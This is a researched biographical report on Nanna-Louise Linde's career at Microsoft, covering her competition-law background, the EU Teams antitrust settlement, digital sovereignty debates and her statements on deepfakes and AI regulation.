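# The career of Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs

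## From competition law in Denmark to Microsoft's regional legal teams, up to 2022

Nanna-Louise Linde, who also publishes as Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde, is a Danish competition lawyer and Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs. She joined the company in 2005. She has held her current post since September 2022, according to *Nanna-Louise Linde*, an undated speaker profile from the Copenhagen Democracy Summit. She leads the staff who represent Microsoft in its dealings with the EU institutions and governments across Europe.

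Most public information about her earlier career comes from two Microsoft texts: an interview from her first weeks in the post, *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*, and the official profile in *About this Blog*, on the company's EU policy blog. Conference organisers and a foundation have reused that profile almost word for word, so several matching pages can amount to a single source.

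### Lawyers and government affairs at Microsoft

A company's government affairs staff deal with governments and legislators and argue for its positions on law and policy. At Microsoft, they work in the same department as the lawyers, called Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA). Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chairman and for many years its chief lawyer, oversees the department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle*.

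Microsoft's regional legal teams also combine commercial work with government relations. Elena Grimme, who leads CELA in Western Europe from Brussels, has a team that supports commercial deals, handles government relations and advises on the regulation of cybersecurity, competition, privacy and international trade, according to Microsoft's *Elena M. Grimme*. Linde held regional posts of this kind for about ten years.

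Her specialism is competition law, known in the US as antitrust law, which prohibits cartels and the abuse of market power. It restricts dominant companies most, because conduct that is legal for a small firm, such as selling one product only together with another, can be illegal for a dominant one. Microsoft had experienced this in Europe shortly before it hired her. In March 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition enforcer, ruled against the company. In September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ruling in all essentials, as Hans Henrik Lidgard, a law professor at Lund University, noted. Lidgard used the case to ask how competition law fits with the protection of intellectual property, a practical question for a company whose business depends on licensing software.

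In *The market for office software* (2009), the Danish Competition Authority estimated that Microsoft held at least 90% of the Danish market for office suites, the packages that combine word processing, spreadsheets and presentations. It also judged the company dominant in operating systems and server software. About two thirds of all office suites in the country were sold under Microsoft's volume licensing agreements, which in the authority's view encouraged customers to buy more and to stay with Microsoft. A company with such a market share needs lawyers who can review its licence terms with competition law in mind. The authority doubted that special Danish measures would have much effect in an international market, so it planned to take the matter to the European Commission instead.

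Microsoft has continued to recruit people who know this field. Its head of competition and regulation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Nicholas Banasevic, spent 21 years in the Commission's competition department, according to Informa Connect's *Nicholas Banasevic*.

### Denmark and Norway

Linde began her career at what she calls a major law firm in Denmark, as a commercial attorney specialising in antitrust law. She told Microsoft's interviewer that the company became aware of her through her lectures and published articles. In the interview and the profiles, neither she nor Microsoft gives her university, her degree, the name of the law firm, the titles of any articles or the year she became responsible for Central and Eastern Europe. The only description of her training in the official profile is "a competition lawyer by training".

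The story of her recruitment is plausible. In 2005 Microsoft was challenging the Commission's 2004 ruling in court, and it would have had reason to notice a young specialist who wrote and lectured on competition law. But this is an inference from the dates, and nothing on record connects Linde with the Commission case, either before or after she joined Microsoft.

Her first post at Microsoft was legal director for Denmark and Norway, and no source gives her a public affairs role in these years. Microsoft Denmark had a separate director of policy and strategy, Jacob Schaumburg-Müller, who argued the company's case around 2008, when Danish politicians were deciding which open file format public bodies should require for their documents. The choice was between ODF, the format of the free suite OpenOffice, and Microsoft's own OOXML. In *Svar fra Microsoft vedrørende henvendelse fra OpenOffice.org*,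 a letter to parliament's science and technology committee, Schaumburg-Müller argued that having several formats of equal standing secures competition and choice. No account of the dispute mentions Linde taking part. Computerworld's *Danish parliament sets rules for open document formats* reports that the outcome was a set of criteria for any format in state use after April 2011, with no choice made between the two, whereas The Register's *Danes ditch Microsoft, take ODF road* (2010) treats it as a victory for ODF. Computerworld's version is probably more accurate, since it is based on a statement from the Liberal Party, whose minister was in charge of the matter.

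### Western Europe, and the addition of government relations

Over the following years she oversaw "different territories across Europe", which she does not list. In 2012 she became Assistant General Counsel, a senior rank among the company's lawyers, and led what she calls the "Western European North and Central" team. She describes the team's responsibilities as "corporate, external and legal affairs, including government relations".

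That wording came into use after she took the post. Smith (2011), in *Human Resources Law Expert Joins Microsoft Legal Team*, called the department Legal & Corporate Affairs, and it still had that name in June 2015, when Microsoft (2015) announced a change in its senior leadership. Linde, looking back in 2022, evidently used the name her readers would know. The word "external" is therefore weak evidence of what she did in 2012. Her mention of government relations is better evidence because it refers to a task, not a department's name.

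Linde said that taking on external affairs "marked an important shift in my career". She did not date the shift, and mentioned it only after listing both her 2012 post and her later one in Central and Eastern Europe. It most likely began with the 2012 post, the first that she said involved government relations.

A legal director advises colleagues inside the company on whether current law allows them to sign a contract, offer a discount or bundle two products. In government relations, the same person deals with ministries that draft laws, parliamentarians who vote on them and regulators who apply them. Much of the law in question does not exist yet, and the company wants to influence it. Legal training still helps, since a lawyer can tell early how a draft clause would affect a product or a licence, but the work also depends on the willingness of officials to listen, and they are free to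 ignore a company's lawyer. The two roles also conflict a little, because the adviser tells the company to comply with a rule that the advocate may be trying to soften.

Linde describes only the attractive side of this, as one would expect in an interview that her employer published to introduce her. She says that she is passionate about the law but also gets energy from "connecting with people and building partnerships", and that combining the two was and is "incredibly fulfilling". More usefully, the interview shows that her responsibilities grew to include dealing with the people who make the rules, and that she regards this as the turning point of her career.

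Microsoft's official profile describes the Western European years differently. It says she was "leading Government Affairs for Microsoft in Western Europe", and mentions neither legal work nor a limit to the north and centre of the region. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit, the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* and the Democracy & Culture Foundation's *Nanna-Louise Linde* use the same phrase. She may have held a second post, purely in government affairs, at some point after 2012. More probably there was only one post, and Microsoft later shortened its description to the part that suits a government affairs executive. Linde mentions no second post in the interview, and her account includes a year and a job title, which the profile lacks, and a more exact territory. If there was only one post, she kept her legal work in 2012 and took on government affairs as well.

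### Central and Eastern Europe

Her next post, as head of CELA in Central and Eastern Europe, covered 32 countries. Fortune Greece's *Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde*, an undated profile from her time in the job, gives her title as Associate General Counsel. It describes her as leading both lawyers and government affairs staff, with her team responsible for all legal matters and all relations with governments and other important authorities. The interview and the official profile also include both legal matters and government relations in this role, whereas the sources differ on her role in Western Europe.

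The Fortune Greece profile also gives the closest indication of when Linde started in the post. It credits her and her team with helping Microsoft build partnerships with European governments "over the past 14 years". If those years are counted from 2005, the profile dates from about 2019 and she held the post by then, though she may have taken it up earlier.

Microsoft divided the region separately for commercial purposes. By 2022 a single "Multi-Country" subsidiary handled operations in 24 of its countries, and Michelle Simmons became the subsidiary's general manager that April, according to AmCham Croatia's *Michelle Simmons to lead Microsoft’s Multi-Country subsidiary in Central and Eastern Europe*. Even with sales combined in one unit, Microsoft still had to deal with each country's own ministries, legislation and procurement rules, which probably helps explain why the region needed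 its own legal and government affairs team.

Smith (2021), in *GC Microsoft Reorganization Memo*, told the CELA department at the end of June that it was starting its largest expansion since 2010 and its biggest reorganisation in 20 years. He called the plan "CELA 2025" and tied it to what Microsoft, its customers and the world would need by the middle of the decade. Linde moved to her present post about fifteen months later, though no source links her promotion to the plan.

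### Olympia and Ukraine

Besides her work with governments in the region on responsible AI, Microsoft credits Linde "and her teams" with two concrete projects in these years. The first is the digital preservation of Greece's cultural heritage, part of Microsoft's AI for Cultural Heritage programme. The official profile does not name the site, but the project is almost certainly the digital reconstruction of ancient Olympia, which Microsoft and the Greek Ministry of Culture and Sports completed in November 2021.

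The fullest description comes from Antigoni Papanikolaou, who led CELA for Greece, Cyprus and Malta with a team of four. In *Antigoni Papanikolaou*, an interview in the lawyers' directory The Legal 500, she lists three products. Visitors to Olympia can use a mobile app to see how the monuments looked more than 2,000 years ago. People elsewhere can explore the site through an interactive 3D website. The third product, hosted by an Olympic museum in Athens, was an exhibit for HoloLens, Microsoft's headset for laying digital images over real surroundings.

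Papanikolaou says that she and a colleague, Tilemachos Moraitis, were involved in the project from start to finish. She does not mention Linde in the interview. Since Microsoft credits the work to Linde's teams, Papanikolaou presumably reported to her, directly or through someone else, but it is not known whether Linde proposed the project, negotiated with the ministry or was only responsible for the region where it took place. Papanikolaou, who joined in 2012 as Microsoft's first in-house lawyer in Greece, also mentions deal negotiations and the company's data centre investment there, so a local legal team of four handled the ministry's archaeological project alongside commercial work.

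The second project is support for the Ukrainian government after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Describing part of this work in the interview, Linde said Russia attacked the government's data centre early in the war with cruise missiles and cyberattacks. By then, Ukraine had moved its digital infrastructure out of the country and into the public cloud, which runs on computers in data centres that technology companies operate and rent out. This protects the records because a missile that hits a building in Ukraine does not destroy data stored in several other countries. By the autumn of 2022, data centres across Europe held vital government data, and Linde said the move allowed the state to keep up its civil and military operations.

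Linde was speaking for a company that sells cloud services, and she gives no figures, dates or contract terms that would show how much of the work Microsoft did. She says only that "we're proud to have supported the government". The official profile claims more, describing her and her teams as "spearheading" Microsoft's efforts for Ukraine, which included partnerships to strengthen cybersecurity and resilience. A regional head of legal and government affairs could plausibly have had much to do, such as working on contracts and dealing with ministries, but neither Linde nor Microsoft says which of these tasks she did.

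Organisations that reuse the profile differ in how they present the projects in Greece and Ukraine. The Democracy & Culture Foundation includes both and names the heritage programme. The Copenhagen Democracy Summit also includes both, but omits the programme's name and adds Europe's competitiveness to the aims of her partnerships. The European Internet Forum leaves out both projects and makes only the general claim that her teams made Microsoft a trusted partner of EU institutions and governments. In the 2022 interview, Linde mentioned Ukraine when answering a question about Europe's dependence on American technology, but did not bring up Olympia.

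## The Brussels post from 2022: appointment, digital sovereignty and competition cases

Linde became vice president for European government affairs in September 2022, returning the job to a company lawyer. John Frank, who led Microsoft's EU team in Brussels from November 2015, had joined the company in Paris in 1994 and worked on competition matters with the Commission, according to the United Nations' *John Frank*. In January 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that Frank would open an office in New York to work with the United Nations, and that it would bring in Casper Klynge, a Danish ambassador, to take over in Brussels on 1 March.

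Klynge had worked for the Danish government, NATO and the EU, in places including the Balkans, Sudan, Afghanistan and Indonesia. His last posting was in Silicon Valley, as the first ambassador of any country to the technology industry. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, he played down the change of employer, writing that he used to help governments understand the tech industry and was now helping Microsoft understand European priorities. The pandemic closed the office two weeks after he started.

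Linde, also a Dane, had worked at Microsoft for 17 years when she took over from Klynge, who could talk to ministers as a former official but had to learn the company. She already knew the company, its licences and its lawyers, but her published career history lists no government work. The interview that introduced her gives no reason for her appointment. However, a complaint about Microsoft's Teams software had been with the Commission since July 2020, which made a competition lawyer a natural choice.

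### The team and its budget

Under the arrangement Microsoft announced in 2020, the head of European government affairs reports directly to Brad Smith and sits on CELA's senior leadership team. Linde probably inherited both the reporting line and the seat, since the remit barely changed. It covers all of Microsoft's government affairs and public policy work across Europe. According to her profile on Microsoft's EU policy blog, her team also helps policymakers "adapt smart legislation". "Adapt" is presumably a slip for "adopt", and organisations that copied the profile have kept it.

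Microsoft declared that it spent between €7 million and €8 million on lobbying the EU institutions in the year to June 2024. The figure comes from LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation*, an October 2024 copy of the company's entry in the EU Transparency Register, where organisations report their own lobbying spending. The entry lists 15 lobbyists, nearly all at half their working time, equivalent to 6.7 full-time jobs. Between €1.3 million and €1.8 million went to outside firms, with the largest share going to the communications agency Burson Cohn & Wolfe. Microsoft says the total also covers conferences, sponsorships and blogs, so it presumably includes the cost of Linde's own blog posts. The register leaves out lobbying of national governments, which her team also does, so the figure of 15 is not the size of her team.

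In May 2026 Microsoft's declared lobbying spending was still €7 million, 40% more than in 2020, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a ranking by campaigners for stricter lobbying rules. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. The campaigners complain that the register has too few staff to check these figures.

Linde attended the Athens Democracy Forum in her first weeks in the post, and Microsoft's 2024 register entry lists that forum and the Copenhagen Democracy Summit among the company's communication activities. In February 2023 a member of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's staff met Microsoft's "new VP for European Affairs", almost certainly Linde, to discuss digital topics.

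### Digital sovereignty

In October 2022 Microsoft's interviewer asked Linde how she saw "strategic autonomy" as a European working for a major American company. In technology, the phrase means much the same as digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to control the technology and data it depends on. Linde first conceded that the growing scrutiny of Europe's reliance on US suppliers was "valid". She attributed the wider debate to a difficult relationship with the previous US administration, the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the energy crisis.

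She added that European governments and businesses should never compromise on their capacity for self-determination, but that sometimes they can keep it only by working with others, including "trusted cloud providers" that can spread data and operations across borders. Her example was Ukraine's transfer of government data to data centres abroad.

Ukraine is a strong example, but only of the risk of military attack. Many European critics worry more about the supplier. A cloud company that stores a customer's data in six countries can still raise its prices, break down or come under pressure from its own government. Linde's answer was that Microsoft had to "earn and maintain" trust.

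Linde was continuing a company line. In 2020 Klynge had also called the concerns legitimate. He cited the view of Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, that digital sovereignty is less about doing everything in Europe than about Europe having the final say over the rules. Linde added a security argument, which the war had made much more persuasive.

On 30 April 2025 Smith announced five European digital commitments, which went further than anything Linde had said in 2022. The first was to expand cloud and AI infrastructure, including data centre operations in 16 countries (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also promised to uphold Europe's digital resilience "regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility", presumably a reference to the fear that Washington might one day interfere with the service. The other three commitments concerned the privacy of European data, cybersecurity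 and economic competitiveness. Customers still have to trust an American company to keep its word, possibly against its own government.

A year later Microsoft published a progress report. Its central claim, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, is that Europe should be able to use global technology under European rules and be confident that it will remain "available, secure, and under customer control". Linde signed neither the 2025 announcement, which Microsoft credits to Smith, nor the progress report, which it credits to Samer Abu-Ltaif, its president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Jeff Bullwinkel, a deputy general counsel for the same region.

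In November 2026 a global outage cut users off from Outlook, Teams, the Microsoft 365 suite and the AI assistant Copilot for a few days. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) describes the effects in Britain. Almost all the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals lost email. Some medical staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled operations, including caesareans. Police forces could not receive crime reports online, and courts cancelled or delayed hearings.

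After a Microsoft outage, lawmakers across Europe called for less reliance on a handful of foreign technology companies, Haeck (2026) reported on 13 November in *A Microsoft outage renews European calls to detox from US tech*. The outage came as EU leaders were meeting in Dublin to discuss AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France and the French AI company Mistral joined the calls, according to Stan (2026) in *Microsoft outage revives Europe's sovereignty push*. Mistral and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in whether Europe reduces this reliance.

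The critics make two arguments that need different remedies. The first is that foreign companies, and perhaps a foreign government, can decide what happens to European public services. The second is that a hospital that gets its email, calls and documents from one supplier loses all of them at once when that supplier fails. The outage is direct evidence only for the second argument. A European company with Microsoft's market share could fail in the same way, so changing supplier would do less to prevent a repeat than using several suppliers, or keeping a backup that works without the main one. Linde's case for trusted providers does not address reliance on a single supplier, and the resilience commitment, as Microsoft summarised it, is about political and trade disruption.

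### The Teams case

Teams, one of the services that failed that week, is also the subject of the best-documented episode of Linde's time in the post. Microsoft's program for chat, calls, video meetings and file sharing was included from its launch in Office 365 and Microsoft 365, the company's subscription suites for businesses, which also contain Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Slack, an American company with a competing program, complained to the Commission in July 2020 that this was illegal tying, the sale of one product only together with another. A German rival, alfaview, complained on 20 July 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings a week later (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2023).

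An employer that needs Word and Excel gets Teams with them, whether it wants it or not. Slack then has to persuade that employer to pay again for something it already has, and can lose the sale even if its program is better. The Commission also suspected that rival programs could not connect to Microsoft's software as well as Teams could. It was also concerned that Microsoft was using the bundle to defend its position in office software, since customers who buy everything in one suite have less reason to look at competitors' individual programs.

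Linde gave Microsoft's answer on 31 August 2023, five weeks after the proceedings opened, in *Microsoft announces changes to Microsoft 365 and Office 365* (Linde, 2023). From 1 October, the company would remove Teams from its main enterprise suites in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and charge €2 a month less for them. New enterprise customers could buy Teams separately for €5 a month, and existing ones could keep the suite they had. Smaller businesses could choose suites with or without Teams. Linde also promised more support for developers who connect rival programs to Microsoft's, and a way for those programs to run the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside their own windows.

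In the text, Linde defended the bundle, pointing out that Microsoft's business suites had included communication tools since 2007 and that customers expected them. She said the changes would "start to address" the Commission's concerns but acknowledged that they might not resolve all of them.

On 25 June 2024 the Commission sent Microsoft a statement of objections, which sets out its formal charges. The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Microsoft over possibly abusive tying practices* (2024) gives its preliminary view that Microsoft was dominant worldwide in online productivity software for professional use and had been tying Teams to that software since at least April 2019. The Commission found Microsoft's 2023 changes insufficient to restore competition.

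The announcement does not explain why, but the reason may be the small discount. By Linde's own figures, a customer who gave up Teams saved €2 a month, while Microsoft charged €5 for Teams alone. A competitor therefore had to match a €5 product for €2 or convince the customer to spend more. The help for developers was also modest, since much of it was pointing them to technical interfaces that Microsoft had already made public.

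On 16 May 2025 Linde presented a much larger offer on Microsoft's EU policy blog. This time Microsoft proposed commitments, promises that the Commission can make legally binding to close a case without finding an infringement. She was more confident than in 2023, calling the package "a clear and complete resolution" of the competitors' concerns. The Commission consulted interested companies over the following month, and after their feedback Microsoft widened the price gap between some suites with and without Teams by 50%.

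The 50% is the increase in the price gap between suites with and without Teams. The law firm Hausfeld's commentary, *No more Teams huddle?*, mistakenly describes it as a 50% cut in the price of the suites without Teams. In an example from Microsoft's draft commitments, a Business Standard suite that costs €12 with Teams would cost €10 without it. The final minimum gap for that suite is €3, which would lower the price without Teams to €9. For the large enterprise suites, the minimum gap is €8, four times the reduction that Linde announced in 2023, according to Microsoft's *Evolving our productivity offerings to resolve European competition concerns about Teams*.

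The Commission made the commitments binding on 12 September 2025. Microsoft may not give bigger discounts on suites with Teams than on those without. Customers in the European Economic Area with multi-year contracts can switch to a suite without Teams once a year for five years. Competing programs get access to calendars, contacts, stored files and login data that is "effectively equivalent" to what Teams gets, and customers who leave can take their messages. The obligations on prices and availability last seven years and those on technical access and data transfer last ten, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*.

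An independent trustee monitors all this, and a fast arbitration procedure settles disputes that the trustee cannot. If Microsoft breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 5% of its daily turnover for each day of the breach. The 10% ceiling also applied to the original case, but the Commission would have had to establish an infringement first, whereas now it only has to show that Microsoft broke a commitment. In exchange, Microsoft avoided any finding that it had acted illegally, and its draft stated that the offer was not an admission that it had.

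The settlement also reversed part of what Linde had announced in 2023. Since 1 November 2025, new enterprise customers have again been able to buy suites that include Teams, but they can now see how much more the bundle costs and decline it. One weak point is that resellers set their own final prices. The draft settlement did not oblige them to pass on the price difference between suites with and without Teams, though it barred Microsoft from rewarding them for larger discounts on suites with Teams.

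Slack and alfaview both withdrew their complaints. Alfaview's chief executive, Niko Fostiropoulos, called the outcome an important signal for Europe's digital sovereignty. Competition bears on the argument about dependence because customers need viable rivals to switch to. Slack's owner, Salesforce, seems to have been less conciliatory, judging by the title of ITPro's *Salesforce says Microsoft's anticompetitive tying of Teams harmed business*. Linde thanked the Commission for the dialogue and said Microsoft would implement its new obligations "promptly and fully", according to The Business Standard's *Microsoft averts EU antitrust fine with unbundled Office and Teams pricing*. The same article notes that Microsoft had paid €2.2 billion in earlier EU fines and had become more conciliatory in recent years.

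Linde was therefore Microsoft's public voice at three of the main stages of the case. Her part in the negotiations is undocumented, although her training would have let her understand the terms in detail. LobbyFacts lists a meeting between Microsoft and Vestager on competition three weeks before the objections, and one with the staff of Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, three months before the offer of May 2025, but names only the Commission's participants. Microsoft's head of competition for the region, the former Commission official Nicholas Banasevic, may well have done much of the negotiating.

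### Other competition posts, and her position in 2026

Linde wrote twice more on related subjects in the autumn of 2023, according to Microsoft's list of her posts. On 24 October she published *Our commitment to cloud gaming in Europe*, about games that run on remote computers and stream to the player. A month later she and Rima Alaily, a deputy general counsel, described Windows updates that Microsoft was testing to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. Six days before that post, Microsoft discussed the DMA with the staff of Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market.

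The latest post on the list dates from June 2025 and concerns the European Accessibility Act. Colleagues have signed the blog's newer articles, including Katarina Wallin Bureau of the European government affairs team, who wrote about police access to electronic evidence in August 2026. But Microsoft's leadership page still named Linde as vice president on 6 August 2026, and the Democracy & Culture Foundation gave her the same title that month. There was no sign of a successor by early December 2026, so she most likely still holds the post.

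## What she has said about AI and its regulation, 2022 to 2026

Linde has said fairly little in public about AI. Her record consists of an interview, two short posts from 2024, a letter and white paper from March 2025, and a debate the following month. Most of it concerns deepfakes, images, video or audio made or altered with AI to seem real. She mentions the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU passed during her time in Brussels, mainly in passing.

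Her earliest remarks date from October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She told Microsoft's interviewer that people "will not fully avail themselves of technology they don't trust", and that regulation should therefore set guardrails that protect their rights and keep markets fair and open. She also said that fast innovation makes it hard to write effective, lasting law. She gave the example of responsible AI, which she had worked on with governments in Central and Eastern Europe. They agreed that AI should be inclusive, accountable, reliable and fair, but she thought these principles were much harder to put into practice than to state.

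If distrust keeps customers away, a company that sells AI gains from rules that reassure them, but it also has a reason to ask for fewer or looser rules if laws quickly become outdated. Linde said that companies, campaign groups and academics should all have a voice in designing guardrails, but did not say which ones she wanted.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Her post of 1 February 2024, *Empowering Europe through technology*, introduced a longer Microsoft document with ideas for the EU's next five years. Responsible AI was one of its five themes, alongside democracy, growth, sustainability and an inclusive workforce. She called new technologies "a double-edged sword" for democracy and said AI should be "safe, secure, and accountable to the European public". The post proposes no law and does not mention the AI Act, although EU negotiators had reached a deal on the act less than two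 months earlier.

She was more specific that May, two weeks before the European Parliament elections, in Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024). By then 27 technology companies had signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Microsoft had briefed candidates and political staff across the EU. It had also offered campaigns and newsrooms a tool for adding "Content Credentials" to their material, which record who made a file, when and where, and whether anyone had edited it. She also announced a public awareness campaign in all 27 member states.

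All of this was voluntary, and she asked legislators for nothing, but she believed politicians had a responsibility not to make or spread misleading AI content themselves. She also wrote that deepfakes had yet to make "any meaningful impact on elections". Microsoft's white paper later reported that experts had found little evidence of such an effect on the European vote.

Her claim that public education is "the first line of defense" is less convincing. Relying on public education leaves voters to detect fakes, and they may have only a few seconds to judge a clip. Credentials help them confirm that a campaign video is genuine, but someone who makes a fake has no reason to attach any.

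### The letter and white paper of March 2025

Ten months later, on 20 March 2025, she did ask for changes in the law. She signed Microsoft's *Letter to the European Commission and European Parliament on Protecting the Public*, addressed to four commissioners, the Parliament's president and its members. It accompanied Microsoft's white paper *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU*, for which she wrote the foreword. Her Microsoft blog post of the same day, *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content across the EU*, repeats that foreword almost word for word.

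"Abusive AI-generated content" is Microsoft's term for synthetic media that people use to harm others. The company focused on children, women and older adults. It consulted five organisations, including the European Seniors' Union and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. Several were already Microsoft partners. The letter lists the organisations as consulted, which does not mean they endorsed every request.

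For children, the main danger is synthetic sexual abuse material, including pictures that pupils make of classmates with "nudifying" tools. Most member states had already updated their criminal law to cover AI-generated images, but their definitions differed. Microsoft therefore supported a revision of the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse that would include realistic images and representations in a common definition. Linde also asked for an expert taskforce on AI-enabled exploitation.

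Linde also asked lawmakers to start discussing an extension of the temporary exemption that messaging services relied on to scan private messages for abuse images. EU privacy law restricts such scanning, and the exemption was due to expire in April 2026. She wanted these discussions to begin while lawmakers worked on a permanent law. Microsoft's PhotoDNA software compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. A newly generated image matches no known fingerprint, so Microsoft wanted the permanent law to allow newer detection methods too. The letter does not discuss how scanning affects people's privacy.

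For women, the concern is sexual imagery made or shared without consent. Linde asked the EU to "adopt" its directive on violence against women, which it had already adopted. The white paper makes clear that she meant the member states, which have until June 2027 to write the directive into national law. Microsoft also saw a loophole in the directive's wording on deepfakes, which refers to a person engaged in sexually explicit activity. A faked nude may show no activity, so the company wanted national laws to mention nudity expressly. Its account is a little muddled, because elsewhere in the paper it says that the offence also covers images of "intimate parts". The gap probably exists only for faked images.

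For older adults, the problem is fraud, such as the case of a French woman who lost hundreds of thousands of euros to scammers posing as Brad Pitt. Microsoft wanted data protection law to recognise the detection of AI-generated fraud as a legitimate purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already mentions fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, but Microsoft complained that national authorities read it too conservatively. It also wanted a clear legal basis in the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on the confidentiality of communications. Fraud detection depends on seeing patterns across many users, but granting this request, like the one on scanning messages, would give companies such as Microsoft more freedom to process personal data.

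The fraud figures in the letter are unreliable. Linde wrote that 42.5% of detected fraud attempts used AI, "representing a 2,137% increase" in three years. According to the white paper, that increase was in deepfake fraud, which made up 6.5% of attempts. Microsoft attributes the figures to a 2024 study of European financial institutions, so they are also poor evidence about older people.

### Making it a crime to remove provenance metadata

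The most original proposal covers all three groups and concerns provenance metadata, which is information attached to a media file that records where the file came from and whether AI made or altered it. Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write a common standard for this metadata. Software that follows the standard signs the record cryptographically, which makes it hard to alter unnoticed, though it is much easier to delete.

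In the letter, Linde asked the EU only to "examine a prohibition" on stripping, tampering with or removing this metadata. Three weeks later, at a debate in Brussels on 9 April, she apparently went further and called for making the removal of such markers a crime, according to a summary by the organiser, the European Internet Forum (*Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, 2025).

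Her position had probably not changed, because the white paper already went beyond the letter. In it, Microsoft suggested that member states update their penal codes in a harmonised way, and supported penalties for intentionally and deceptively removing the information on whether a file is authentic or AI-made. Microsoft compared the offence to removing the identification number from a car. Under its proposal, people could still delete personal details if they kept that information, and the law would protect journalists, whistleblowers and researchers who test these systems.

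The organiser's summary mentions none of these limits, though Linde may have stated them. Without the limits, an activist who deletes a name from a photo's metadata for safety could be committing a crime. The summary also refers to watermarks, which are signals inside the image or sound itself, whereas the letter refers to metadata.

The requirement of deception causes a different problem. Microsoft singles out large social media platforms because making AI companies label content achieves little if platforms then strip the labels. But a platform that automatically removes metadata from every upload, perhaps to save space or protect privacy, is not trying to deceive anyone, so the offence probably would not cover it. A regulatory duty to preserve the labels would work better, and Microsoft would have to change little to comply because its own network, LinkedIn, already displays them.

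Labels also help some victims much less than others. A warning that a voice is synthetic could stop a pensioner from sending money, but a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake. Microsoft in effect concedes this when it says that such images do lasting harm "whether real or synthetic". Quick removal and the criminal law on making and sharing these images matter more for her. Microsoft was testing one way to remove them quickly with the service StopNCII. Victims create a fingerprint of an image on their own device, without sending the image, and Microsoft uses the fingerprint to remove copies from Bing's image search.

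At the April debate, Linde also acknowledged that technology companies both contribute to the problem and help solve it. In the white paper, by contrast, the harm comes almost entirely from "bad actors" who misuse AI. She called for enforcement and updates to existing laws, but the summary records no proposal from her to make AI developers liable for abuse. Another speaker, the investigative journalist Marie Bröckling, wanted to hold everyone involved accountable, from app developers to payment processors.

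### What has happened to the requests

The EU has banned AI "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

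The ban addresses a harm that Linde had raised, but it applies to the tools used to make faked nudes, whereas she wanted criminal law to reach the people who make and share them. On tools, the white paper cited the policy of GitHub, Microsoft's platform for sharing software, which prohibits programs designed to create such images. The ban is closer to what Bröckling proposed. No source attributes it to Linde, Bröckling or Microsoft.

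The member states still have until June 2027 to carry out the directive on violence against women. Labelling has progressed further. In the white paper, Microsoft urged the EU to start work in good time on a code of practice for the AI Act's Article 50, which requires companies to make AI-generated content identifiable. By August 2026, Microsoft's *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* listed that code among the documents guiding the company's disclosures. The code helps companies attach labels, which is separate from punishing people who remove them.

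Microsoft also kept campaigning on the ePrivacy Directive. Before the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the company recommended modernising and simplifying the directive, according to its paper in the German parliament's lobbying register.

### Microsoft's position on the AI Act

Others at Microsoft have stated the company's position on the Act. In 2021, a year before Linde's appointment, Microsoft supported the aims of the Commission's draft but warned against "a too prescriptive approach". It gave the example of a restaurant that uses a text analysis service to find praise in customer reviews, and then to search job applications for key words. The second use can affect someone's rights, and the supplier may not know about it. Microsoft wanted the duties to fall mainly on whoever is closest to the people affected, in this case the restaurant.

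The fullest statement came from Microsoft's president. In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) backed testing and risk management for high-risk systems and clear labels on AI-generated content. He also asked for duties on the most capable general models, "safety brakes" on AI that controls infrastructure such as power grids, and licensed data centres to run those systems. This is a lot of regulation for a company to request, though Microsoft would obtain a licence more easily than a small competitor.

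In a June interview with Euronews (2023), Smith said that if safety brakes keep AI under human control, "we'll recognise that this is not an existential risk". Linde's own posts do not discuss the dangers of highly advanced AI.

In January 2025, weeks before the Act's first prohibitions took effect, Microsoft asked the EU to clarify what developers must do to prevent their customers from breaking the rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates* reported that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, promised more documentation and updated contracts. In July 2025 Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's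 code of practice for AI models* (2025).

Linde herself has said little about the Act. In April 2025 she praised the general direction of EU regulation, and the white paper with her foreword calls the Act "a key regulatory milestone". None of the posts on Microsoft's list of her writing is about the Act, and she has made no known public remark on the 2026 amendment.

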